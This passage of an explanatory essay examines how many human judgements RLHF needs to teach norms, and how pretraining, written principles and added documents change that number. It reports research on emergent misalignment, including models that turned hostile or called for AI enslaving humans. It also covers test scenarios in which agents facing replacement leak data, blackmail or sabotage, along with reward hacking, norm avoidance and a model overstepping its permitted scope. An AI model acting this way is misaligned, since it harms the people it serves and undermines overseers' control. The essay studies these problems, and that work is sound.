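The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Mbrice and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that the findings concern only these two raters. The trained system also never swerved left, though that was the right answer in half the scenarios. A preference for heroism doesn't by itself explain why a car would swerve right but not left. The reward model may have fitted the data badly, and Mbrice and colleagues describe it as overfitting to noise in the preferences. The system did learn to keep going in a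 control where that was always the right answer. But a system that ignored the scenario could also have passed, so the control doesn't rule out a failure to learn when to swerve left. Asking the raters to label the 40 test scenarios directly would show whether the system had learned their preferences.

### Would global representation take 100 million samples?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that RLHF faces a trilemma, in which no system can at once represent the full range of human values, withstand attacks and changes in its environment, and remain feasible to train. They estimate that current datasets contain 1,000 to 10,000 samples, and say that representing the whole world would take 10 million to 100 million. The main text doesn't derive the larger figure.

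Sahoo and colleagues define a system as representative if its estimate of how much people value its behaviour is close to the population average. Estimating an average doesn't require a sample that grows with the population. Researchers need about 9,600 randomly chosen people to estimate, within one percentage point and with 95 per cent confidence, what share of a population would forbid a disclosure, whether that population is a million or eight billion. They need about 10 million people for the same precision in each of 1,000 separate groups, and about 100 million for 10,000 groups. Sahoo and colleagues' range is therefore reasonable for a much more demanding goal than the one they define, and only if the learner can't use one group's opinions to predict another's.

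A similar assumption leads to their result that computation grows in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions of context. With 50 yes/no dimensions, a learner that treats each context as a separate problem has about 10^15 problems to solve and can't finish. But if norms are conjunctions of conditions on the same 50 features, about 1,160 clean samples are enough, by the bound for finite spaces.

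Their third assumption concerns perturbations, such as hostile prompts and corrupted data. They define robustness as a high probability of acceptable behaviour under a random perturbation, but then calculate the resources needed from the worst one. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails under fewer than one in 1,000 random perturbations, a developer needs to see it pass about 3,000 of them without a failure, but those tests cannot rule out a single disastrous perturbation that an attacker might find. Sahoo and colleagues accept that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings.

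Sahoo and colleagues' figure for current datasets is too low. It fits early work such as a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which trained each of its Atari-playing systems with about 5,500 human comparisons. But the 2022 InstructGPT rankings, which Sahoo and colleagues cite, contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. SynPref-40M, which the developer Skywork described in 2025, has 40 million pairs, within the range that Sahoo and colleagues say global representation would require. However, AI models did most of the labelling under human guidance.

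Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger point when they object that the judges are too few and too alike. They sometimes use the same symbol for the number of judges and the number of comparisons, although the two can be very different. They assume about 1,000 judges, while InstructGPT had about 40. Even if OpenAI had picked those 40 at random from the whole world, their average opinion on a yes/no question could easily have been 15 percentage points away from the world's, however many comparisons each judge made.

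## How much of the needed bias does pretraining supply?

A language model is pretrained on a vast number of accounts of people keeping and betraying confidences before it receives any human feedback. This pretraining affects RLHF twice, because developers usually start both the language model and the reward model from a pretrained model. If the pretrained model already favours the judges' norm, a modest number of judgements may be enough for training to produce that norm. If it favours another rule that fits the same judgements, training will probably produce that rule instead.

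### The KL penalty as a prior

Let β (beta) be the constant that multiplies the KL penalty in the last step of RLHF, π₀(y) the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained model gives to it, and r(y) its reward. Training maximises the average, over answers drawn from π, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The best possible π can be written down directly. Define

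π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting it for the reward turns the whole average into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof.

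In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes's rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best model would always give the highest-scoring answer. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in which models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

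Suppose the only two answers are to reveal Anna's salary or to decline, and the reward model scores declining two points higher. The table shows how often the best possible model would decline.

| β | If the starting model declines once in 10 tries | If it declines once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

The constant β sets the weight of the reward relative to the prior. A reward gap of about 1.6 points matches the accuracy of InstructGPT's labellers. With β at 1, this gap multiplies the odds by about five, as much as a single judgement from one of those labellers should. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 12 million, as if ten independent labellers had all agreed. Developers choose β, and it need not reflect the number of judgements behind the score.

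The Bayesian reading is also limited because its prior is over answers, while the confidentiality example needs a prior over norms. In the formula, a high reward for answers that keep Anna's salary private doesn't make answers that keep Tom's debts private more likely, because those have their own prior probabilities and rewards. Any generalisation from one to the other has to come from the reward model or from the weights the language model uses for both.

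In practice, the KL penalty may do little more than stopping training early, which also keeps the model close to its prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the starting model, training with the penalty gets a higher score from the reward model but no more of what people actually want.

### Answers the model almost never gives

According to the table, a small enough β can make even a one-in-a-million answer the normal one. But the language model learns only from answers it writes, so it must first produce that answer during training. An answer with probability p takes 1/p tries on average to appear. For a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once, the model needs 29 tries if p is one in ten, and about three million if p is one in a million. If a model wrote one answer to each of InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 final training prompts,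 it would produce a one-in-ten answer about 3,100 times, but would have only a 3 per cent chance of ever producing a one-in-a-million answer.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability of the rewarded output matters. They rewarded small models only for producing one exact line from a film. Beforehand, they trained some copies on the line to raise its starting probability.

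| Model | Chance of the line before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the line first | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, trained on the line first | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the line first | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Comparing copies of the same model is most useful because their size and design are the same. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the table, started at zero and learned nothing, but it learned the line perfectly after the extra training.

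A more informative reward can avoid this problem. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the line, Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. On a competition mathematics problem, 3.92 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were correct before training. This rose to 10.2 per cent when only the final answer counted, and to 92.2 per cent with credit for intermediate steps. Reward models trained on comparisons also give graded scores. If judges have preferred a vague hint about Anna's salary to the exact figure, and silence to a hint, the model being trained can learn to stay silent in stages. But the intermediate scores are guesses if the judges never compared such answers.

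*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified language model. If the starting model gives the right answer with probability α, training needs a number of scored answers proportional to 1/α. If the starting model does no better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. For example, the chance of randomly producing a particular sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 is one in 10^30. Scoring each word as the model writes it removes the exponential growth, but people usually score whole answers.

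Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a pretrained model's existing good answers more common. As evidence, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes findings that pretrained models often catch up with their versions trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts. It also warns that when few answers are possible, a model given enough attempts will sometimes be right by accident.

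A good starting probability can also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE, a simple method that current ones build on. Suppose a model has three ways to answer Tom's question. It can explain that Anna spoke in confidence (probability 1/6, reward 1), change the subject (4/6, reward 0.9), or reveal the figure (1/6, reward 0). The average reward is about 0.77. REINFORCE raises each answer's internal score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. The explanation gains 0.039 and changing the subject gains 0.089. The average gain, weighted by probability, is 0.044, and only answers that gain more than this become more common. The explanation therefore becomes rarer, even though it is the best answer and the average reward goes up.

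In the examples that Huang and colleagues construct, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training makes that answer exponentially rare. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit real improvement acts too late. Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the collapse by repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the most recent version of the model. But a model trained this way can end up far from the pretrained one, so the original prior no longer constrains it.

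### Does the penalty save samples?

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the one it started from, can reduce the number of samples training needs. Without the penalty, the number needed to come within ε of the best result grows with 1/ε². With it, the number grows with 1/(βε) when ε is small, where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and ε is 0.001, the penalty reduces the number from a million to 10,000, leaving out constants.

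The saving depends on the starting model's coverage, meaning how well the reward of answers it rarely gives can be inferred from the answers it usually gives. Zhao and colleagues' method first collects feedback on the starting model's answers, and then on those of an improved model. Its sample bound is the larger of two terms, and the second is D²/β², where D is larger when coverage is worse. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, D² is roughly d when coverage is best. With 4,000 features and the same β, the method therefore needs about 400,000 samples instead of 10,000, which is still fewer than a million.

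*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that collects feedback continually. The total reward the learner loses grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, rather than with the square root, as in the usual bounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the square root by 10.

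Both results measure success by reward minus penalty, which can be misleading because it makes the task easier. With a very strong penalty, the best model is almost identical to the starting model, so a learner can match it with no feedback. The penalty reduces the number of samples needed by discouraging movement away from the prior, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the prior is.

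### Moral judgements without human labels

One way to measure the prior is to see how well a pretrained model can judge acts when nobody tells it the answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The model gets a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and has to label each one true or false. The method looks for labels that support one another:

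1. Give a few claims random labels.
2. Pick a claim and propose a label for it.
3. Measure how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and remove contradictions.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, to avoid getting stuck.
5. Repeat with other claims.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested this method on four pretrained models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. On 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of people's everyday moral judgements, its labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance when simply asked. The method also beat the post-trained chat versions of the same models and roughly equalled models trained on human labels.

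The results varied more on ETHICS, a set of scenarios that tests several kinds of moral reasoning. Mistral-7B rose from 67 to 96 per cent on common-sense morality, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Models trained on human labels did better than the method's own labels here.

These scores give a rough estimate of how much bias pretraining supplies. The estimate assumes that half the claims are true and that a model is wrong equally often about true and false ones. A learner that knows nothing then needs one bit to settle each claim, and a model that is right 81 per cent of the time already has 0.30 of that bit. Pretraining gave Mistral-7B about 0.76 bits per claim on common-sense morality and 0.03 on utilitarian comparisons. Closing the remaining gap may take fewer judgements than these figures suggest, because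 a single correction can fix many mistakes if they follow a pattern.

The high scores call for some caution because ETHICS was public before developers trained these models, so some of the answers may have been in the pretraining text. The human labels also come mostly from English-speaking crowd workers, whose opinions resemble much of that text. The method selects whichever consistent labelling is most natural for the model, and it cannot detect when a hospital or another culture has different norms.

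Alizadeh and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model. The method labelled 4,000 examples, and an initial reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. The final reward model agreed with human judgements between 71.3 and 75.4 per cent of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. A language model trained with the final reward model won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

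Pretraining may also supply a way to tell people's values from their mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved a learner can't get from behaviour alone. Somebody who has read about chess will assume that a champion who makes a weak move in a match for a large prize has blundered, but that he may want his small daughter to win if he makes the same move against her. Text is full of assumptions like this, and a model can use them to infer whether a judge who lets breaches of confidence pass late in the afternoon is making a mistake.

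### How little post-training has to change

If pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, a small amount of further training should produce large changes in behaviour. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made this case in *LIMA* by training a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use.

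The experiment's results on norms were less encouraging. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned safety. The model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten written with malicious intent. A model can learn from a few hundred examples to answer politely and in full, but this conflicts with declining to answer.

Later work measured the size of the change to the pretrained model. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab argue that reinforcement learning takes in roughly one bit of information per scored answer. They found that training a small set of added weights worked as well as training all the model's weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris and colleagues brought a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights to 91 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems by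 training only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, 208 bits in total. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), estimate the length of the shortest program that would adapt a pretrained model to a task, and find that a few kilobytes are often enough.

At 0.36 bits per judgement, the most that one of InstructGPT's labellers could provide, 208 bits would take at least 580 judgements, and three kilobytes would take at least about 67,000. These minimums are for tasks such as mathematics and translation, and nobody has shown that a norm about confidences needs a change of similar size. Training also has to find the right small change, and the 208 bits don't include what the pretrained model contributes to that change's effect.

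An experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much the pretrained model can determine the result of training. They trained models on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are good. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, a Qwen model already strong in mathematics improved. OLMo 3 fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school mathematics problems, though its general knowledge hardly changed. Random rewards on a few prompts reinforce whatever the model was already most likely to write. A developer who looked only at Qwen's scores could easily conclude that the feedback had taught it something.

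### Narrow training with broad effects

The bias from pretraining also determines how broadly a model generalizes from its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The trained model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

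In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had asked for it in order to teach a security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Both datasets taught the same coding habit, so the difference must come from what else the examples suggest about whoever writes such code.

The descriptions "writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful" and "harms people when it can" fit the original 6,000 examples equally well. If pretraining has made the second 100 times as probable as the first, another 6,000 similar examples will leave the odds at 100 to 1, because both descriptions predict them equally well. Only examples outside coding can distinguish the two. This is the same problem as in the confidentiality example, except that pretraining supplies the prior and a far worse rule replaces the one about health.

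Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why models trained to give bad advice in a single field become malicious more generally. They found that a model can learn to confine its bad advice to that field, but only if training also penalises changes in its answers elsewhere. Compared with this narrow solution, the broad one fitted the training data better for the same size of change, was less sensitive to disturbances, and had more effect on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text. Pretraining has apparently made general malice easier for the model to represent than malice confined to one subject.

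Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reached a compatible conclusion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified patterns of activity inside models that correspond to kinds of character, including one typical of morally dubious speakers in the pretraining text. This pattern became stronger in models that had learned to misbehave, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

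Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026) generalise this in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many characters who appear in text, and they argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example then counts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. If this is right, the effects of good feedback could spread as widely as those of bad feedback. A model that learns to keep Anna's secret may become more like a discreet person, and so keep Tom's debts private too, without any judgements about debts.

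It would also explain why so few judgements can be enough, since choosing one of 1,000 equally likely characters takes only about ten bits. But the developers get the whole character, including any traits they didn't ask for. The theory is also little help with norms that no familiar character follows, such as one hospital's rules about who may see which records.

### Reward models start with values too

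The KL penalty applies only to the language model, but the reward model also starts from a pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

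Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma group included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama group included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words before any preference training.

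They then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

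An ordinary Bayesian learner would lose its initial bias faster than this if the comparisons contained relevant evidence, but most of them presumably don't. People comparing two recipes or two pieces of code reveal little about whether they value freedom above love, so training on those comparisons does little to change the pretrained model's bias on that question. The number of comparisons that bear on a value matters more than the total, just as the number of decisive sentences a child hears matters more than how many sentences the child hears overall.

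Single words are a limited test, and Christian and colleagues trained only small models themselves, with two or three billion weights. But the gap between the original Llama and Gemma models generally increased with size. Developers who swap one pretrained model for another may therefore change the values their system learns, even if they train it on the same judgements.

### When a simple, wrong rule wins

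A bias towards simple rules can favour a wrong rule even when the feedback contradicts it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes this argument with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks. The paper compares a simple solution that gets some cases wrong with a complex one that gets them right. After n samples, the log-odds in favour of the simple one are approximately

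Δλ ln n − ΔL n,

where Δλ (lambda) is how much more complex the right solution is, and ΔL is how much worse the simple one predicts each sample on average. The second term grows faster, so the right solution wins in the end. Until n/ln n reaches Δλ/ΔL, the simple one is more probable.

Suppose the right norm needs the equivalent of ten more adjustable parameters than a shortcut, which makes Δλ about 5. If the shortcut adds 0.01 units of prediction error per sample, training starts to favor the right norm after about 4,200 samples. If the exceptions that the shortcut ignores are ten times rarer, the added error falls to 0.001 and the switch takes about 54,500 samples. A model trained on 33,000 samples would learn the right norm in the first case and the shortcut in the second, even though the shortcut predicts the feedback less accurately in both.

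The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility. The formula holds for large samples and an ideal Bayesian learner, while real training adjusts weights step by step. But the paper cites one experiment, by Carroll and colleagues, in which small networks moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, much as the formula predicts. The simpler solution was the one that generalised.

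Pretraining can change the result because it changes how complex each idea is for the model. For a network with random weights, "breach of confidence" is a much more complicated idea than "mentions an illness". Both may be about equally simple for a model that already represents them, which would reduce Δλ and the number of samples needed to learn the right norm. The insecure-code experiments show that pretraining can also make a bad solution simple.

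### Knowing the norm is not enough

One objection to much of this evidence is that predicting norms is different from following them. In the example with Anna's salary, the starting model revealed the figure nine times in ten, but it might still have labelled "It's fine to tell Tom what Anna earns" false every time. Alizadeh and colleagues' benchmark scores measure only this kind of labelling.

The distinction affects how many samples training needs. If the model already represents the norm, feedback only has to connect it to the model's behaviour, which may take a few hundred examples. But feedback has to make that connection in every kind of situation where the norm applies, including long tasks where following the norm makes it harder to finish. A model that declines requests politely in conversation may have had little feedback on what to do when the quickest way to finish a task is to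 open someone else's files.

A recent case at OpenAI looks like a failure of this sort. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. "Do only what you have permission to do" is a short norm that appears throughout human writing, and a model this capable could surely state it.

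The case doesn't show that the model overstepped because it had too few judgements about permission. The report doesn't give the number of such judgements OpenAI collected, and nobody has described a second copy of the model trained on more of them. Other explanations fit equally well. Rewards for completing tasks may have outweighed the feedback about scope, in which case more samples of the same kind would change little. The reward model may have scored some violations highly because they looked like initiative. The instructions may have left the limits unclear, or the tests may have put the model in situations unlike any in its training. To isolate the effect of sample size, OpenAI would have to train copies of one model on different amounts of feedback about scope, keep everything else the same, and count how often each copy oversteps.

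## Which biases can be added on purpose, and what do they save?

Pretraining leaves a language model with biases that nobody chose, but developers can add others deliberately. They can write the norm down, train the model on texts about it, change which cases it treats as similar, or restrict the rules it can adopt. A bias that suits the norm reduces the number of human judgements the model needs to learn it, and researchers have measured this reduction in a few cases.

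### Stating the norm

The most direct way to add a bias is to tell the learner the rule. The sentence "Don't pass on what somebody told you in confidence unless they agree or somebody is in danger" specifies one of the 9,921 conjunctions of at most three conditions. By the earlier bound, 244 labelled cases are enough to learn such a rule from examples, but a learner that understands the sentence and acts on it needs no labelled cases.

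In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced many human judgements with written principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles, and a model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles. These comparisons replaced human labels about harmlessness, though people still judged helpfulness. *Self-CTRL* (2026) groups the method with others that train on a language model's judgements. Constitutional AI depends on pretraining, because a model has to understand a word like "harmful" before it can apply a principle containing it.

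Some later methods need no training on the principles. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) put the principles in the prompt of a model that already follows instructions. The model writes an answer, evaluates it against the principles, criticises it and revises it. They report that this improved compliance even with principles quite unlike those that earlier training had emphasised. A hospital could use this method to add its own rules about records without collecting any human judgements.

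*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes how to train a model to do this kind of reasoning well. Each training prompt comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool of principles, so the model can't succeed by learning one fixed set. The researchers then tested the model on principles it had never seen.

A learner given a written rule still has to interpret its words. For example, it must decide whether a friend's confession that he drinks too much means somebody is "in danger". If each of the norm's three conditions has four plausible readings, the sentence has 64 versions, and choosing among them takes six bits. At 0.36 bits per judgement, the learner would need at least 17 judgements from InstructGPT's labellers.

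Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, add that rules can contradict one another and can miss preferences that people find hard to put into words. They cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot's laws conflict, so it stands still while its human colleagues are in great danger. But they point out that systems that learn norms entirely from experience need large samples and offer no guarantees, and they recommend combining rules with learning.

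A learner can also exploit a rule's exceptions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an assistant that pestered Anna until she agreed to let it reveal her salary would obey the confidentiality norm as written.

Finally, a model may state one principle and act on another. *Self-CTRL* trained models to make the two agree, and agreement also improved on 84 new requests. This helps developers find out which rule a model has adopted, but a model can describe a bad rule accurately and still follow it.

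### Explaining the norm before giving examples

Documents about a norm can settle a question that the examples leave open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a Llama model on different documents, then on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things.

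The cheese conversations were identical, but the first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American political positions. More conversations about the same cheeses couldn't have separated the two values, because both values predict the same cheese choices.

Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The example conversations used in training contained nothing similar. Training on documents and then examples reduced the rate of these actions from 68 to 5 per cent for one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent for another. After training on examples with written-out reasoning but no documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

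Without the documents, the first model needed about 40 times as many examples to do equally well. The second needed about 60 times as many if the examples contained no written-out reasoning, and about 10 times as many if they did.

These ratios leave out the documents, which total 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the average example were 500 tokens long, the largest set of 80,000 examples would contain about as much text as the documents. Training on the documents therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but not necessarily the total amount of text. Li and colleagues trained only one model for each amount of data. With enough examples containing reasoning, the second Qwen model did almost as well without the documents. The examples were demonstrations of good behaviour, so the ratios might be different for human comparisons.

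The content of the documents mattered too. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with the same rules plus reasons and the same rules plus many detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour in new situations. One Qwen model twisted its safety policies to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. A reason can rule out readings that the wording allows. For example, a model trained on the reason that people keep confidences to protect trust has a basis for inferring that Anna's agreement doesn't count if she gave it under pressure.

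Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar advantage from including reasons in the training examples. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime in fictional tests.

| Additional training data | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
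| Refusals to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios like the tests. Conversations in the first set of refusals averaged about 3,000 tokens. If the advice conversations were about as long, there were only about 1,000 of them.

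Much of this saving came from Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. A model rewrote every piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The advice therefore drew on a great deal of earlier work on what Claude should value and how to apply those values.

Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misconduct in those scenarios but not in a broader set of automated audits. "Behave well" and "behave well in scenarios of this kind" both fit the data, and the model seems to have learned something closer to the narrower rule. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model trained on documents about a constitution may memorise it without acting on it.

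### Texts about conduct before any feedback

Developers can also try to create a bias with examples of how people or machines behave, without stating a rule. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*. Because Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, the strip gave them 1,387 sentences that were already labelled. They trained BERT, an early language model, on half of these, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 61 to 91 per cent. Human participants agreed with the comic's labels 82 per cent of the time.

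The BERT model was less reliable on plot ideas from a 1928 guide for writers, where it got 74 per cent right without further training. Another network reached the same accuracy with answers that were almost uncorrelated with the right ones (0.06), presumably by nearly always giving the more common answer. BERT's answers had a correlation of 0.34, which rose to 0.54 after some training on the plots. Frazier and colleagues didn't train a copy of BERT on the plots alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how many labels the comics saved. They also note that the model ignored context, that it learned American norms, and that anybody could teach it the opposite values by swapping the labels.

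The training data of current language models includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model may learn from these accounts how an AI assistant is supposed to behave, and that later training can't correct this if a good and a bad assistant would act alike in every situation that training covers.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They removed most of the text about AI from one model's training data. To the data for two others, they added machine-written documents that made up about 1 per cent of the total. The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one. The added documents described situations from only some of the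 questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AIs helped more than removing bad examples, and it also helped on questions with no matching documents. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to behave well, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9 per cent for the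 model pretrained with the added documents.

Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. We therefore can't conclude that the documents were worth more than 270,000 comparisons. A fairer test would use feedback on deception and power-seeking.

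The effect may also be narrower than these figures suggest. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained copies of the model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The copy trained on documents about good AIs did better on Tice and colleagues' questions, but in more realistic conversations and tasks it did about as well overall as the copy trained on documents about bad ones.

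Tice and colleagues added about 16 times as much text as OpenAI and spread it through pretraining, while OpenAI added its text afterwards. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so its experiment doesn't show whether the documents would make safety training more efficient. Still, a bias can help a model answer multiple-choice questions about AI conduct and have little effect on how the model behaves.

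### Cases that people find similar

A learner's measure of similarity between cases is also a bias, because it determines how much each judgement affects predictions about other cases. Suppose a learner scores the disclosure of a friend's diagnosis at −1 after one judgement, and predicts the score of any new case by multiplying −1 by the case's similarity to that disclosure. If the similarity is 0.9 for disclosing the friend's salary and 0.2 for mentioning the stranger's bad knee, it predicts scores of −0.9 and −0.2. If the two similarities are swapped, it learns something like the health rule from the same judgement.

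Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, measured how much this matters. They asked people to rate the morality of 50 acts and how similar the acts were to one another. They built simple learners whose measures of similarity between acts came from different language models. Each learner spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the acts and receiving scores based on the human ratings, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

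Learners whose similarities matched people's more closely did better on the new acts. The closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality score and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. Similarities between old and new acts mattered most, as Wynn and colleagues had predicted from a mathematical analysis. They found a similar pattern for fairness, honesty and most of the other values they tested. The exception was how difficult people thought an act was, which probably depends more on the individual.

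The evidence about safety during learning is weaker. With human-like similarities, the morality learners got higher average scores while they were still learning, but made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). In simulations, Wynn and colleagues deliberately corrupted the similarities, and learners with more accurate ones learned faster and made fewer bad choices.

Wynn and colleagues don't convert these correlations into a number of judgements saved. The acts all came from one category of a moral dataset, and the raters were English-speaking Americans. The task is also too easy for large language models. In a text version, even the worst of nine models averaged fewer than three bad choices.

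### Learning a bias from many norms

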